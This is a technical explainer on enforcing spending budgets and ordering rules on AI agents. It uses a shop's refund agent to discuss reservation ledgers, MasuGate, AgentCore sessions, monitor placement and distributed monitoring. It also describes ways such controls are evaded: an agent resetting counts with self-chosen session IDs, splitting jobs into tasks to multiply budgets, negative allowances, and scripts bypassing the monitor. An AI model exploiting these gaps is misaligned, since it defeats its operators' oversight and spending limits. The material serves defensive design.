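A reservation is an amount set aside from a shared limit before an action runs. The shop keeps a ledger with two totals, the money spent and the money reserved, and handles each refund in four steps:

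1. The ledger checks whether the money spent, the money reserved and the new refund fit within the limit together. If they do, it adds the refund to the reserved total. The check and the addition must be atomic.
2. The enforcement point sends the payment with an identifier, which stays the same if it has to send the payment again.
3. If the payment succeeds, the ledger moves the actual cost from reserved to spent and releases anything left over. If the payment definitely failed, the ledger releases the whole amount.
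4. If nobody knows whether the payment succeeded, the money stays reserved until somebody finds out.

These steps preserve an invariant, a statement that stays true after every change:

spent + reserved ≤ limit

The spent and reserved totals both start at zero. The ledger accepts a reservation only if the sum of the two totals stays within the limit. Settling moves money from the reserved total to the spent total, which cannot raise the sum as long as the action costs no more than the amount reserved for it. Releasing reserved money lowers the sum. The sum therefore never exceeds the limit, and since the reserved total is never negative, neither does the spent total.

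For a budget stored in one row of an SQL database, a single statement can do the first step:

```
UPDATE budget
SET reserved = reserved + 200
WHERE spent + reserved + 200 <= 1000;
```

If two requests arrive together, the database locks the row for one and makes the other wait, then rechecks the condition with the new total. If the statement changes no row, the enforcement point refuses the refund. For a 24-hour budget, the same atomic step must first remove expired payments from "spent". Each payment's 24 hours should start when the payment service makes the payment, which may be some time after the reservation.

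The ledger must also reject negative amounts, since a reservation of −$200 would make $200 more available. Because of a bug, version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* accepted a negative allowance when an agent shared its budget with a helper, which increased the first agent's own allowance. The ledger in *TrustBound* (2026), a design for payments by agents, rejects negative amounts before it writes anything. *TrustBound* also takes the price only from the signed checkout, so an agent cannot reserve $1 and then pay a $200 bill.

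The table tracks the shop's $1,000 budget over an afternoon when the agent has already refunded $400. One customer paid in euros, so the shop learns the cost in dollars only after the payment service converts the money.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The afternoon begins | $400 | $0 | $600 |
| The agent requests $200 for a sofa | $400 | $200 | $400 |
| It requests the euro refund, which will cost at most $160 | $400 | $360 | $240 |
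| The euro refund succeeds and costs $148 | $548 | $200 | $252 |
| The sofa payment times out, with an unknown outcome | $548 | $200 | $252 |
| The enforcement point retries it with the same identifier | $548 | $200 | $252 |
| The agent requests $200 for a table | $548 | $400 | $52 |
| It requests $100 for a rug, and the ledger refuses | $548 | $400 | $52 |
| The payment service confirms that it paid for the sofa once | $748 | $200 | $52 |
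| The table payment definitely fails | $748 | $0 | $252 |
| The agent requests the rug refund again, and the ledger accepts | $748 | $100 | $152 |

The retry is the same payment, so it does not need a new reservation. Wei and Xiong call the identifier an idempotency key. A payment service that recognizes the key will not pay a second time. If the service does not support these keys, the enforcement point has to check the original payment's status with the service before trying again.

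The enforcement point should create the key itself, because a model that has lost track of a refund may propose it again as a new call. But the repeated call would still get a new key. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate check for such repeats. It groups most calls by tool and target, so a second payment to the same target needs new approval even if its other details have changed.

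Releasing the sofa's $200 automatically after, say, ten minutes would be unsafe. If the ledger had done so before the rug request, it would have accepted the rug refund, and the total could have reached $1,048 because the sofa payment had in fact gone through. Wei and Xiong count a payment with an unknown outcome as committed until the service reports what happened. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime that releases a reservation only if the call certainly never started. If the outcome is ambiguous and there is no better measurement, the runtime charges the full amount.

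This caution can leave money reserved that nobody will spend. In *TrustBound*, if a task has claimed $300 of a $500 travel allowance, the $300 stays reserved even after the allowance is retired, because the design has no automatic way to reclaim it. The shop should have somebody check old reservations against the payment service's records, or forgotten ones will gradually use up the budget.

### Costs that vary

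The invariant fails if an action costs more than its reservation. This can happen with a language-model call, because the price depends on how much text the model produces. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and presents a library that reserves an estimated cost before each call and returns the unused part afterward. The default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, and an adaptive method reduced the median to 2.11 times. Using the provider's own token counter brought reservations close to the actual cost but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

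Reserving too much temporarily blocks other calls. If $10 remains and each call costs $1 but reserves $5, only two calls can run at once. If calls reserve too little, spending can exceed the limit. Khan's guarantee does not cover reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the maximum output setting does not limit. For these models, the provider's own limit on reasoning has to be applied first.

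*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) allows some risk of reserving too little. In its simulation of a group of purchasing agents, the system reserves 52% of each purchase's value, which should cover the loss from a bad purchase 95% of the time. This is reasonable for a budget of estimated risk, but a strict cash limit has to reserve the maximum possible amount. In the paper's tests, the bookkeeping took a median of 2.6 microseconds and used 240 bytes per active reservation. These tests ran in memory on one machine, without permanent storage or crash recovery, so a ledger that has to survive a crash would be slower.

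### A global lock, a hand-written transaction or declared policy state

The simplest way to make the check and the action atomic is a global lock. It lets only one governed action at a time go from its check to its effect, so no other governed action can change the state in between. But a refund then has to wait for any other governed action in progress, even an address change that doesn't affect the budget.

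A developer can instead write a database transaction that locks the budget, checks it, makes the change and commits. Only actions that use the same budget wait for each other. However, this puts the rule inside the payment code, so even changing a 24-hour window to seven days means editing code that moves money.

Peng built MasuGate to keep the rule in a separate policy while locking only the state it depends on. The policy author writes the rule, and the developer who maintains the budget declares which parts of the stored state each query and action uses. In simplified form, the shop's version would be:

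```
policy:       deny refund when refunds.total(24h) + amount > 1000

declaration:  refunds.total  reads   refund-budget
              refund         writes  refund-budget
```

"Refund-budget" is a name for the shared state. When the agent requests a refund, MasuGate collects the names that the policy and the action use, locks them, evaluates the policy, records the result, and then releases the locks. An action on another budget uses a different name, so it does not have to wait.

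| | Global lock | Hand-written transaction | MasuGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that wait for each other | All governed actions | Those that share state | Those that share state |
| Where the rule is | Policy | Payment code | Policy |
| Main way to get it wrong | An action that skips the lock | A mistake when editing the code | A missing name in a declaration |

Declaring more state than an action needs only makes actions wait unnecessarily, but omitting state it does need allows stale authorization again. MasuGate cannot detect the omission, so its guarantee depends on the developer's declarations. The guarantee also depends on every change to the budget going through MasuGate, and a script that edits the database directly would bypass MasuGate.

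### MasuGate's experiments

Peng tested a prototype with a PostgreSQL database, repeating each random workload with five seeds. In the main test of correctness, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Cedar with the running total passed in as context, the workaround described earlier, made 80.8 transfers on average. A simple check without coordination made 79.4. The global lock, the hand-written transaction and MasuGate each made exactly 50.

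The next experiment measured speed, with 32 clients making 512 transfers across 16 budgets. When the work inside the lock took almost no time, MasuGate completed 88.9 transfers per second, about the same as the hand-written transaction and 13% fewer than the global lock. With 10 milliseconds of added work per transfer, MasuGate completed 86.4 per second, slightly fewer than the hand-written transaction, while the global lock fell to 52.7. A global lock is therefore good enough for very short actions, but its throughput drops quickly as actions get longer.

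Peng tested how easily people could change the rules by making five edits to a budget policy, such as adding a limit for each agent. With MasuGate, the edits changed 18 lines of policy and four lines of trusted code. The same edits to the hand-written version changed 22 lines, all in trusted code. Line counts are only a rough measure of effort, but they show how much each approach changes the trusted code, where edits are riskier.

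The last experiment simulated 256 purchasing tasks with limits on daily cost, team budgets and stock. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6 tasks on average, of which 59.0 were valid. Its built-in cost guard checks and charges in one step, and kept every user within the daily cost limit. The violations were of the team budget and stock limits, which the toolkit checked in a separate step before the database changed. Omnigent completed 107.6 tasks, of which 66.2 were valid. MasuGate completed 70.6, all of them valid.

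Peng designed these workloads to cause conflicts and used scripts in place of language models. The results show what happens when agents compete for the same budget, but not how often this happens in real deployments. The tests also covered only effects inside one database. A refund, by contrast, goes through an outside payment service, which cannot take part in the shop's database transaction. Peng recommends reserving the money before such a call and settling afterward, but leaves the design and testing of that method to future work.

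### Approvals that go stale

Waiting for a person's approval can make the gap between the budget check and the payment much longer. Suppose $200 remains in the shop's budget at 14:00, when the agent asks a manager to approve a $200 refund. At 14:20, another copy of the agent refunds $200 to someone else. The manager approves the first request at 14:30, but the budget is now empty. Peng calls this a stale approval.

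The shop could check the budget again at 14:30 and refuse the refund. This protects the budget, but the manager has wasted time and the customer may already have heard that the refund was coming. Alternatively, the shop could protect the $200 while the manager decides. Peng compared several ways to do this in a test with one transfer awaiting approval, one rival for the same budget and 16 unrelated transfers:

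| Method | Approved transfer | Unrelated transfers during the wait | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a global lock until the person decides | Succeeds | None of 16 | Waits |
| Release the lock and check again | Fails | All 16 | Succeeds first |
| Hold only the affected budget | Succeeds | All 16 | Waits about a second, then fails |
| Reserve the amount | Succeeds | All 16 | Fails immediately |

A larger test had 64 clients, up to 64 teams and a one-second wait for approval. Checking again lost every pending approval because a rival always used the money first. Holds and reservations lost none, but they slowed other work when the system was busy. With 64 teams, 18.0% of unrelated transfers finished during the wait when MasuGate simply checked again, compared with 12.4% under reservations and 7.5% under holds. A real manager takes far longer than a second, which leaves more time for unrelated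 work to finish but also for a rival to take the money.

Reserving the amount is the best choice for the shop, as long as the reservation expires if the manager does not answer. Expiry is safe here because the enforcement point has not yet sent the payment. It would not have been safe for the sofa refund, because the payment service might already have paid it.

A reservation protects only the money. While the manager deliberates, the shop might learn that the customer's account has been stolen, so the system should check the other rules again before it pays. *Provable Authority* (2026) combines a reservation with this second check. In its example, an agent proposes a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, and two people must approve exactly the same transaction. The system then checks the policy again and confirms the reservation before it issues a single-use authorization.

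### One limit for several agents

If each agent has its own limit, five agents are sure to stay within $1,000 only if their limits total no more than $1,000. The shop could give each agent $200, but then an agent with two $200 refunds to make would have to refuse one, even if the other four had spent nothing.

Agents that recruit helpers make a fixed division harder. *Concordat* subtracts a helper's allowance from the budget of the agent that recruited it, so the two cannot spend the same money. When Khan had several helpers draw on one unlocked counter at the same time, they exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. With a properly locked counter, they exceeded it in none. Khan's library, written in the programming language Rust, also makes budgets impossible to copy. Code that spends a budget after handing it to a helper does not compile, so the limit no longer depends on a developer remembering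 to lock the counter.

Wei and Xiong's proposed model, Agentic Access Control (AGAC), uses a shared ledger. AGAC grants an agent authority for one task as a set of permitted effects, such as reading certain receipts or spending up to $50. They prove that if the ledger reserves amounts atomically from a task budget B, the effects it commits never exceed B, no matter how many agents share the task, how often they retry or when they act. The proof uses the same invariant as the refund ledger.

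The theorem assumes that:

- The ledger is available whenever an agent needs a reservation. If a network fault cuts it off, the enforcement point must refuse the action.
- Services recognize idempotency keys or can report what happened to an earlier request.
- The accounting is honest, so a service that charges $230 does not report $200.

The assumption about network faults is a design choice. Guan prefers to keep a rate limiter running during a fault, even if its copies of the count temporarily differ. That makes sense when the worst result is a few extra requests to a website, but with refunds, two halves of the system could each spend the same $1,000. The theorem also covers only the effects that the ledger records, so every tool that can pay a customer has to use the ledger.

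Someone can also get around a task budget by splitting a job into ten tasks. Each task gets its own budget, so a limit of $1,000 per task allows $10,000 in total. Wei and Xiong address this in a corollary by adding a rolling budget for the person or organization behind the tasks, and every task must reserve from it. Dogwood's budget rule has a similar weakness, since AWS keeps a separate history for each session and lets the caller choose the session ID.

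Wei and Xiong have not measured AGAC in a running system. The evidence that reservations work comes from tests such as Peng's and Khan's.

### Limits held by the payment system

A limit is harder to bypass if the system that moves the money also enforces it. In *Provable Authority*, the agent never gets unrestricted access to the company's bank account. When it proposes to pay a $3,800 invoice, a ledger reserves the amount, and a gateway issues a one-time authorization tied to that reservation and that exact transaction. If two requests arrive when there is only enough money available for one, the ledger handles them one at a time, so it reserves money for the first and rejects the second for insufficient capacity.

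*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) divides the work between a ledger and a payment provider. The provider issues payment instructions, such as single-use virtual cards, each with its own spending limit. The ledger records an amount for every instruction and keeps the sum of those amounts within the agent's budget B. For each instruction j, let aⱼ be the total charged, uⱼ the limit the provider set and rⱼ the amount in the ledger. The design requires:

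aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ for every j, and r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ B

Adding up the charges then gives a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ B. With a $1,000 budget, the ledger could allow five cards with limits of $200 each. If a merchant tries to charge $230 to one of them, the provider declines the charge, even if the agent has agreed to it. The ledger does not need the final price in advance or a record of retries, because the provider must keep the total charged to each card within its limit, including fees and repeated attempts. The guarantee fails if the provider adds a fee on top of the limit or accepts a charge without an instruction.

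Refunds return money to customers, so the shop cannot use spending cards for them. It could pay refunds from a separate account that starts with $1,000 and cannot be overdrawn, and wait 24 hours before replacing the money from each refund. If the shop's ledger mistakenly allowed a sixth $200 refund within 24 hours, the payment would fail because the account would be empty.

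## Choosing what the monitor sees and whose history it keeps

A ledger can add correctly and still enforce the wrong limit if it counts the wrong set of refunds. The shop has to decide whose events belong in one history, which is the scope of the limit. It also has to decide where to place the monitor, because a monitor can refuse only the calls that pass through it.

### What each scope makes the budget mean

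Suppose that in one day, four copies of the refund agent handle 60 conversations with 50 customers, who have 75 separate problems between them. "At most $1,000 in any 24 hours" then allows very different totals:

| One history for each | Most the shop could pay out that day | What the limit contains |
|---|---|---|
| Task, such as one broken lamp | $75,000 | Repeated refunds for the same problem |
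| Session, here one conversation | $60,000 | A conversation that goes wrong |
| Customer | $50,000 | Excessive refunds to one person |
| Copy of the agent | $4,000 | A copy that malfunctions |
| Organization, here the whole shop | $1,000 | The shop's total loss |

To enforce the budget as the shop defined it, the monitor must keep one history for the whole shop, across all tools and sessions. The narrower limits can still be useful additions. A customer who receives $900 in a day may deserve a closer look even if the shop's total is within budget.

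A monitor can enforce a narrow rule on a broad history by matching a field. For example, if one history covers the whole shop, the identity rule can search it for a successful check with the right customer number. But if each conversation has its own history, no formula can add up the day's refunds, because each history is missing most of them.

### Sessions in AgentCore

AWS's AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session ID with its requests. If the policy engine contains a temporal policy, a request without an ID fails. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new ID for each conversation. It suggests a stable ID for each user when a limit must last all day, and an ID for each task when an agent works through several steps. A new ID for every request would leave the temporal policies with no history to evaluate.

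AWS warns that a temporal rate limit applies only within one session, and that a new session begins a new count. In its banking example, once the agent reaches the $60,000 trading cap, the policy denies all trades until a new session begins. An agent that chose its own session IDs could therefore reset the count, so the shop should assign them in its own software. If the agent runs on AgentCore's hosting service, the shop's application supplies the ID once, and AWS carries it from step to step in a signed token that the agent cannot alter.

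The gateway combines the session ID with the caller's authenticated identity, so two customers who use the same ID still have separate histories. If each request carries a customer's identity, the gateway therefore can't keep a shop-wide total. On a gateway without authentication, all callers who send the same ID share a history, so one caller's refunds count against another's limit. AWS describes temporal policies on such gateways as advisory only.

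The shop could try to build a shop-wide budget by having all four copies of the agent use one identity and one permanent session ID. That would have several drawbacks:

- AgentCore handles one authorization request at a time in each session, so the four copies would have to wait for each other. AWS recommends narrow sessions for this reason.
- Adding or updating a temporal policy ends the engine's active sessions, and a new session starts with an empty history. If the agent had refunded $1,000 by noon and the shop then edited its identity rule, the agent could refund another $1,000 that afternoon.
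- The 24-hour maximum window would still rule out a weekly budget.
- Sessions do not extend across AWS accounts or Regions. A shop with one gateway in Frankfurt and another in Virginia would have two budgets.

AgentCore's sessions work well for rules about the order of steps in a conversation, such as the identity check. The $1,000 budget belongs in the shop's own ledger, which every copy of the agent uses and which persists when the policy changes.

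### Where the monitor sits

A monitor can run inside the agent program, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or at the service that produces the effect. Each position covers different events:

| Event | Agent program | Tool gateway | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calculates a refund in its own code | Yes | No | No |
| The agent checks a customer's identity through the gateway | Yes | Yes | No |
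| The agent calls the refund tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent cancels an order, which triggers an automatic refund | The cancellation only | The cancellation only | The refund only |
| An employee makes a refund by hand | No | No | Yes |

A monitor inside the program receives the most detail, but the shop has to install it in every agent. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a system that connects monitors to agents and records what each connection can control. In programs built with the LangGraph framework, AgenticRV can hold back a call to a guarded tool but can only observe most other steps, such as which branch the program took. Ferrando notes that AgenticRV does not protect a monitor from malicious code running in the same process.

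A gateway sits outside the agents' code and can serve many agents at once. AWS's gateway can apply temporal policies to tool calls, messages to other agents and calls to language models, but only if the agent sends them through it. Control over a message to another agent ends once the message is delivered. AgenticRV, for example, can block an outgoing request to a remote agent, but it cannot control what that agent does after receiving one.

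The payment service handles every refund, whoever or whatever requested it, but it usually has no record of identity checks or managers' approvals. The shop can enforce the budget there and the identity rule at the gateway. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, which applies the same idea to operations on a computer. Rex runs scripts in a language with no system access of its own, so a script can read a log file or restart a service only through operations that Rex provides. Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy. AWS has also released a local engine for Dogwood and a Dogwood-based sandbox for agents, so history-dependent rules can now also be applied outside the gateway.

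### When the monitor has enough information

A monitor rarely receives everything that happened. Software in front of it selects some events, removes some fields and may replace others with labels. Ferrando gives an exact test for whether the remaining information is enough. Let h and h′ be any two histories that could occur, view(h) what the monitor receives, and answer(h) the correct decision under the rule. The view is sufficient if:

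view(h) = view(h′) implies answer(h) = answer(h′)

A correct monitor exists exactly when any two histories that look identical to the monitor need the same answer, since it could then in principle look up the right answer for each view. If two such histories need different answers, any monitor will get one of them wrong.

Ferrando's experiment with incident reports shows that an incomplete view can make a monitor allow unsafe actions or block legitimate ones. An agent had to obtain approval for an incident before sending a report about it. Approvals happened in LangGraph, while reports went through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. The agent made eight attempts to send a report, six of them unsafe. When the monitors received events from both systems, sorted by incident, they blocked all six and allowed the other two. When Ferrando removed the incident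 labels from the temporal monitor's view, it allowed a report on one incident because a different incident had been approved. When that monitor received only the MCP events, which included no approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports.

The shop would have the first problem if its monitor received "identity check passed" without the customer number. Filtering can also change what a time limit means. Another of Ferrando's monitors required an approval within the last six steps it received. If the shop copied this rule and then stopped sending the monitor routine order lookups, those six steps would cover a longer period and older approvals would satisfy the rule, even though nobody had edited it. A limit in minutes avoids this problem.

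### What blocking needs in order to prevent every violation

Ferrando also proves that a monitor can prevent every violation of a safety property under four assumptions. The examples show how the shop could fail to meet each one:

| Assumption | How it could fail at the shop |
|---|---|
| Every effect passes through a point where the system can refuse it | Canceling an order triggers a refund that does not go through the gateway |
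| Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so each decision uses the effects that have actually occurred | Two refunds pass against the same total |
| The system waits for a monitor that rejects every call that would break the rule | The monitor runs in the background and reports the violation after the payment |
| A rejection or a monitor failure reliably stops the call | The monitor times out and the gateway sends the refund anyway |

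The proof adds one effect at a time. At the start nothing has happened, so nothing has broken the rule. Blocking a call leaves the record of effects unchanged. The system releases a call only after the monitor has confirmed that the record will still satisfy the rule with that effect added, so no step can introduce a violation.

The shop can check its own system against these assumptions. The second will probably be the hardest to meet, because the shop wants several copies of the agent to work at once. Ferrando allows this if the check and the release are atomic, or if a separate argument covers overlapping calls. For the budget, the ledger's invariant that spent and reserved money never exceed the limit is such an argument. The fourth assumption requires a choice between convenience and prevention. A fail-closed system refuses calls when its monitor fails, while a fail-open system lets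 them through, which keeps customers served during the fault but loses the guarantee.

### Refused attempts that block later calls

A monitor has to treat attempts and effects differently, or one refused call can make it refuse everything that follows. Suppose the shop writes its identity rule as "the agent never requests a refund before an identity check" and refuses refunds whenever the rule is violated. The agent makes its request too early, then corrects the mistake:

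| Time | Event | Monitor for "never requests" | Monitor that judges the current request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent requests a refund without a check | Refuses, and the rule is now violated | Refuses |
| 10:02 | The customer passes the check | Still violated | Records the check |
| 10:03 | The agent requests the refund again | Refuses | Allows |

The first monitor applies its rule correctly, because the agent did make a forbidden request at 10:00 and blocking the payment did not erase the attempt. But the monitor's refusal at 10:03 does not mean that the second request is unsafe. At the enforcement point, the shop needs the second monitor, which determines whether this refund is acceptable given the checks that have taken place. The shop can record the early attempt separately for anyone reviewing the agent's behavior.

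Ferrando warns that clearing the monitor's memory after each refusal can erase approvals and withdrawals of approval that still matter. If the shop did this, one refused refund would erase the record of every customer's identity checks in that history. A monitor that stays in violation is useful when the shop wants to abandon a task after a single forbidden attempt. Each task should then have its own monitor, so that one failure does not stop the others.

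### Several agents and no single order of events

Ferrando's proofs assume one central record that lists events in the order they arrive. A gateway can keep such a record for its own calls, but if several agents run on different machines and send each other messages, there may be no single order that all of them can observe. *Partial Order RV* says the usual approach is to interleave the events of all processes into one sequence, but argues that some rules are easier to express with a partial order. A partial order places one event before another only if the same process performed them in that order or a chain of messages leads from the first to the second, and it leaves all other pairs unordered.

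*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) uses a partial order to let each agent decide based on what it has learned so far. In one example with a team of coding agents, a TestRunner tests a patch, a Security agent scans it, an Orchestrator proposes merging it into the main code, and a Committer decides whether to merge. The Committer may merge only if the tests have passed and it knows of no later failure, the security scan meets a similar condition, and both results are for the version now proposed.

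Each agent keeps a vector clock, a list of how many events it knows about from each agent. The run below leaves out both the Security agent and the messages that assign the work. The three numbers count the events of the TestRunner, the Orchestrator and the Committer.

| Event | Clock of the agent involved |
|---|---|
| The TestRunner starts on the patch | 1, 0, 0 |
| The tests pass | 2, 0, 0 |
| The TestRunner sends the result | 3, 0, 0 |
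| The Committer receives the result | 3, 0, 1 |
| A later test fails | 4, 0, 0 |
| The TestRunner sends news of the failure | 5, 0, 0 |
| The Orchestrator proposes the merge | 0, 1, 0 |
| The Committer receives the proposal | 3, 1, 2 |
| The Committer decides to merge | 3, 1, 3 |
| The Committer receives news of the failure | 5, 1, 4 |

When the Committer decides, the first entry in its clock is 3, so its history of the TestRunner ends with the sending of the good result. The failure was the TestRunner's fourth event. No chain of messages connects the failure to the decision in either direction, so the two events have no order. A monitor with a central log sorted by sending time would have found the failure and blocked the merge.

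The Committer does not need the TestRunner's whole history to evaluate the rule. The method works as follows:

1. After each event, every agent calculates the current value of each formula from its own last event, using the recurrence for "since" described earlier. For the TestRunner, the formula is "the status has been neither failed nor pending since the tests passed".
2. The agent attaches its clock and the latest values it knows to every message it sends.
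3. The receiver compares the clocks. If the message has a higher count for some agent, the receiver copies that agent's values from the message. Otherwise it keeps its own, so an old message that arrives late cannot replace newer information.
4. When it has to decide, the agent combines the stored values with its own data, such as the version number in the proposal.

Bollig proved that the value each agent calculates always matches the formula's definition, and checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant. Monitoring the code-review rule took less than a tenth of a millisecond per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The added data grows with the number of agents. For a different rule with 16 conditions, it rose from 1.1 kilobytes with two agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

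Rule writers must also specify whose history an operator such as "since" refers to. Bollig asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three times to write a workflow in which one agent's decision depended on another agent's past. In one run, the model first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history, then found the mistake with its own tests. Each of the three final versions gave the right result for all 27 histories Bollig tried.

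The proof concerns what an agent knows when it decides, so a correct decision can still have a bad result. If the shop had one agent for fraud checks and another for refunds, the refund agent might pay a customer while a fraud warning was on its way. The shop could have the refund agent request the latest fraud result just before each payment, which would shorten the time between check and payment but add a delay. The refund agents would still need a shared ledger for the budget, because local knowledge is not enough to enforce it.

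Causal Past Logic works best for evidence that travels in messages, such as test results and approvals, but it does not ensure that the agents send those messages or wait for them. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem before deployment by searching a model of the agents' coordination for event orderings that lead to races, deadlocks or missed handshakes, and using each failure to repair the design.

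### What the event log has to provide

Every stateful decision depends on the log behind it. InfoQ lists what Dogwood's documentation requires of anyone who runs the language on their own systems, and most of the requirements would apply to any monitor:

- **Trusted timestamps.** If the log dates a 10:00 refund to 9:00, its $200 becomes available again an hour too soon the next day.
- **Authenticated events.** An identity check should count only if the record comes from the service that performed it. A statement by the model that the customer passed is not evidence.
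- **Consistent names.** If a developer renames the refund tool and the policy still adds up calls under the old name, the total stays at zero.
- **Durable storage.** If a crash erases the last refund, the monitor will calculate the next total without it.
- **Separate tenants.** When several businesses share a system, one business's history must never reach another.

The documentation also asks operators to log decisions, so that someone can later find out why the engine refused a refund.

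Recording events slows the system slightly. In Ferrando's tests, writing each event to an audit file added about 76 microseconds per operation, and passing each record to the operating system immediately added another 10. Neither setting forced the data onto the disk, so a power failure could still have erased recent events. The shop should store a reservation permanently before it sends the payment, even though this takes longer. It also needs to detect missing events. AgenticRV marks a monitor as out of step if an event fails to reach it, which is a reason to stop relying on that monitor's results.

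Someone with access to the log could also alter it afterward. *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026) proposes a way to merge several agents' local records into one consistent log that works with Merkle trees. A Merkle tree computes a short code from each record and combines these in stages into one code for the whole log. Changing any record changes the final code, so an auditor who kept the original code can detect the edit. The auditor cannot tell from the code whether a record was true when the system wrote it.

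### The privacy cost of keeping histories

A history of tool calls may contain customers' names, account numbers and complaints, because each event can include the call's inputs and outputs. Even a list of actions without those details can be sensitive. In one of AWS's examples, a rule prohibits a healthcare agent from contacting outside services after it has read a patient's chart, so the history has to record that the agent read the chart.

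The shop can reduce what it keeps by applying Ferrando's sufficiency test to each rule. The budget needs the time, amount and outcome of every refund, but no names. The identity rule needs a customer number, a time and a result, but not the documents the customer showed. For a rule that compares account numbers, the shop could store a code made from each number with a secret key, because equal numbers would still produce equal codes.

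AgentCore deletes session events after 24 hours, but a customer may dispute a refund weeks later, so the shop also needs an audit log that it keeps for longer. The shop can give the monitor a short history with few fields and let only a few employees read the full log.

Removing data from the monitor's view means trusting whatever replaces it. In another of Ferrando's tests, the temporal monitor received only a yes-or-no label for whether an outgoing report contained a secret, not the report's text. In one run the label was wrong, and that monitor would have released the report. A second monitor, which read the text but had no access to the approval history, blocked it. Across 34 decisions, each monitor alone let through two of the six unsafe calls, while the two together stopped all six and blocked no safe ones. The shop could divide its data the same way, so that only a monitor that keeps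 no history reads customers' messages.

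## Planning an agent's exit, compared with a vehicle leaving its operating domain

So far, the enforcement point has applied limits by refusing the next call. That protects the limit but can leave a customer with half a refund, or a payment in progress that nobody is watching. An exit condition ends the agent's permission to continue alone and starts a prescribed handover or stop. The shop already has one: the agent must hand over to a person when the payment service becomes unreliable. But that rule does not specify who takes over, what the agent must put in order first, or when it may start again. Engineers of automated vehicles have had to settle these questions, because a car on a motorway cannot simply stop making decisions.

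### How a vehicle leaves its domain

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions a system is designed to work in, such as motorways in dry weather. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) explains that J3016 requires a fallback when a failure affects the vehicle's driving or when the vehicle leaves its ODD. If the trip cannot or should not continue, the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as "a stable, stopped condition". The minimal risk maneuver is the driving that brings the vehicle to that condition.

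The level of automation determines who performs the fallback. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system must reach the minimal risk condition without help. Ferreira and Fallahi point out in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) that this affects the hardware, because enough sensors, computers and brakes must keep working after a fault to complete the maneuver.

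Brettin and colleagues report that ISO 34503, a standard for describing operating domains, requires the handover or the minimal risk maneuver to start when the vehicle reaches the domain's border. A vehicle that detected the border only on arrival would complete the handover or maneuver outside the domain. Ferreira and Fallahi describe research on monitors that detect an approaching limit and reduce what the vehicle does before its driving becomes unsafe.

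Stopping does not always make a vehicle safe. ISO's *Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) covers the two simplest maneuvers, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. Several of Brettin's coauthors had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They found the maneuver unsafe under their assumptions.

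The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found that people use "minimal risk condition" in two senses. The attainable condition is the best state the automated system can reach given its limitations. The expected condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of the automated system's weaknesses. A system that can only stop in its lane reaches the attainable condition by stopping there, even if a better system would have reached the shoulder.

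Brettin and colleagues use a construction zone to show how a planned exit can fail. The vehicle drives itself to the zone, which lies outside its ODD, and calls a remote operator, who steers it through and returns control at the far end. If the radio connection fails halfway, the operator cannot steer, and the automated system may be unable to stop safely because its makers did not design it for these conditions. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk maneuver without the operator.

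### What the UN regulations require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describes as performing the driving task on motorway-type roads. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The text that MarkLines publishes sets out a sequence for returning control to the driver:

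1. The system issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over. Any built-in display that the driver was using for something else switches off.
2. The system keeps driving while it waits. The driver can override it at any time.
3. If the driver does not respond appropriately, the system brings the car to a stop.

Under the regulation's original text, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the transition demand before it begins to stop, except after a severe failure. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk maneuvers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 meters in ten seconds, then needs another 163 meters to stop if it brakes at a moderate 4 meters per second squared. To stop inside its domain, it would have to issue the demand more than half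 a kilometer before the border.

Regulation 157 covers only one kind of system. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a general framework for automated driving. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind. The framework consists of Global Technical Regulation 26 and a parallel Regulation 185, under two different treaties. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to its treaty on July 30, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

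The new rules contain fewer fixed numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that they rely more on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, than on pass-or-fail tests. The draft technical regulation set no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end fully stopped with its parking brake on, but where it stops can vary with the situation and the system's abilities. It might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway, or drive to the nearest parking spot.

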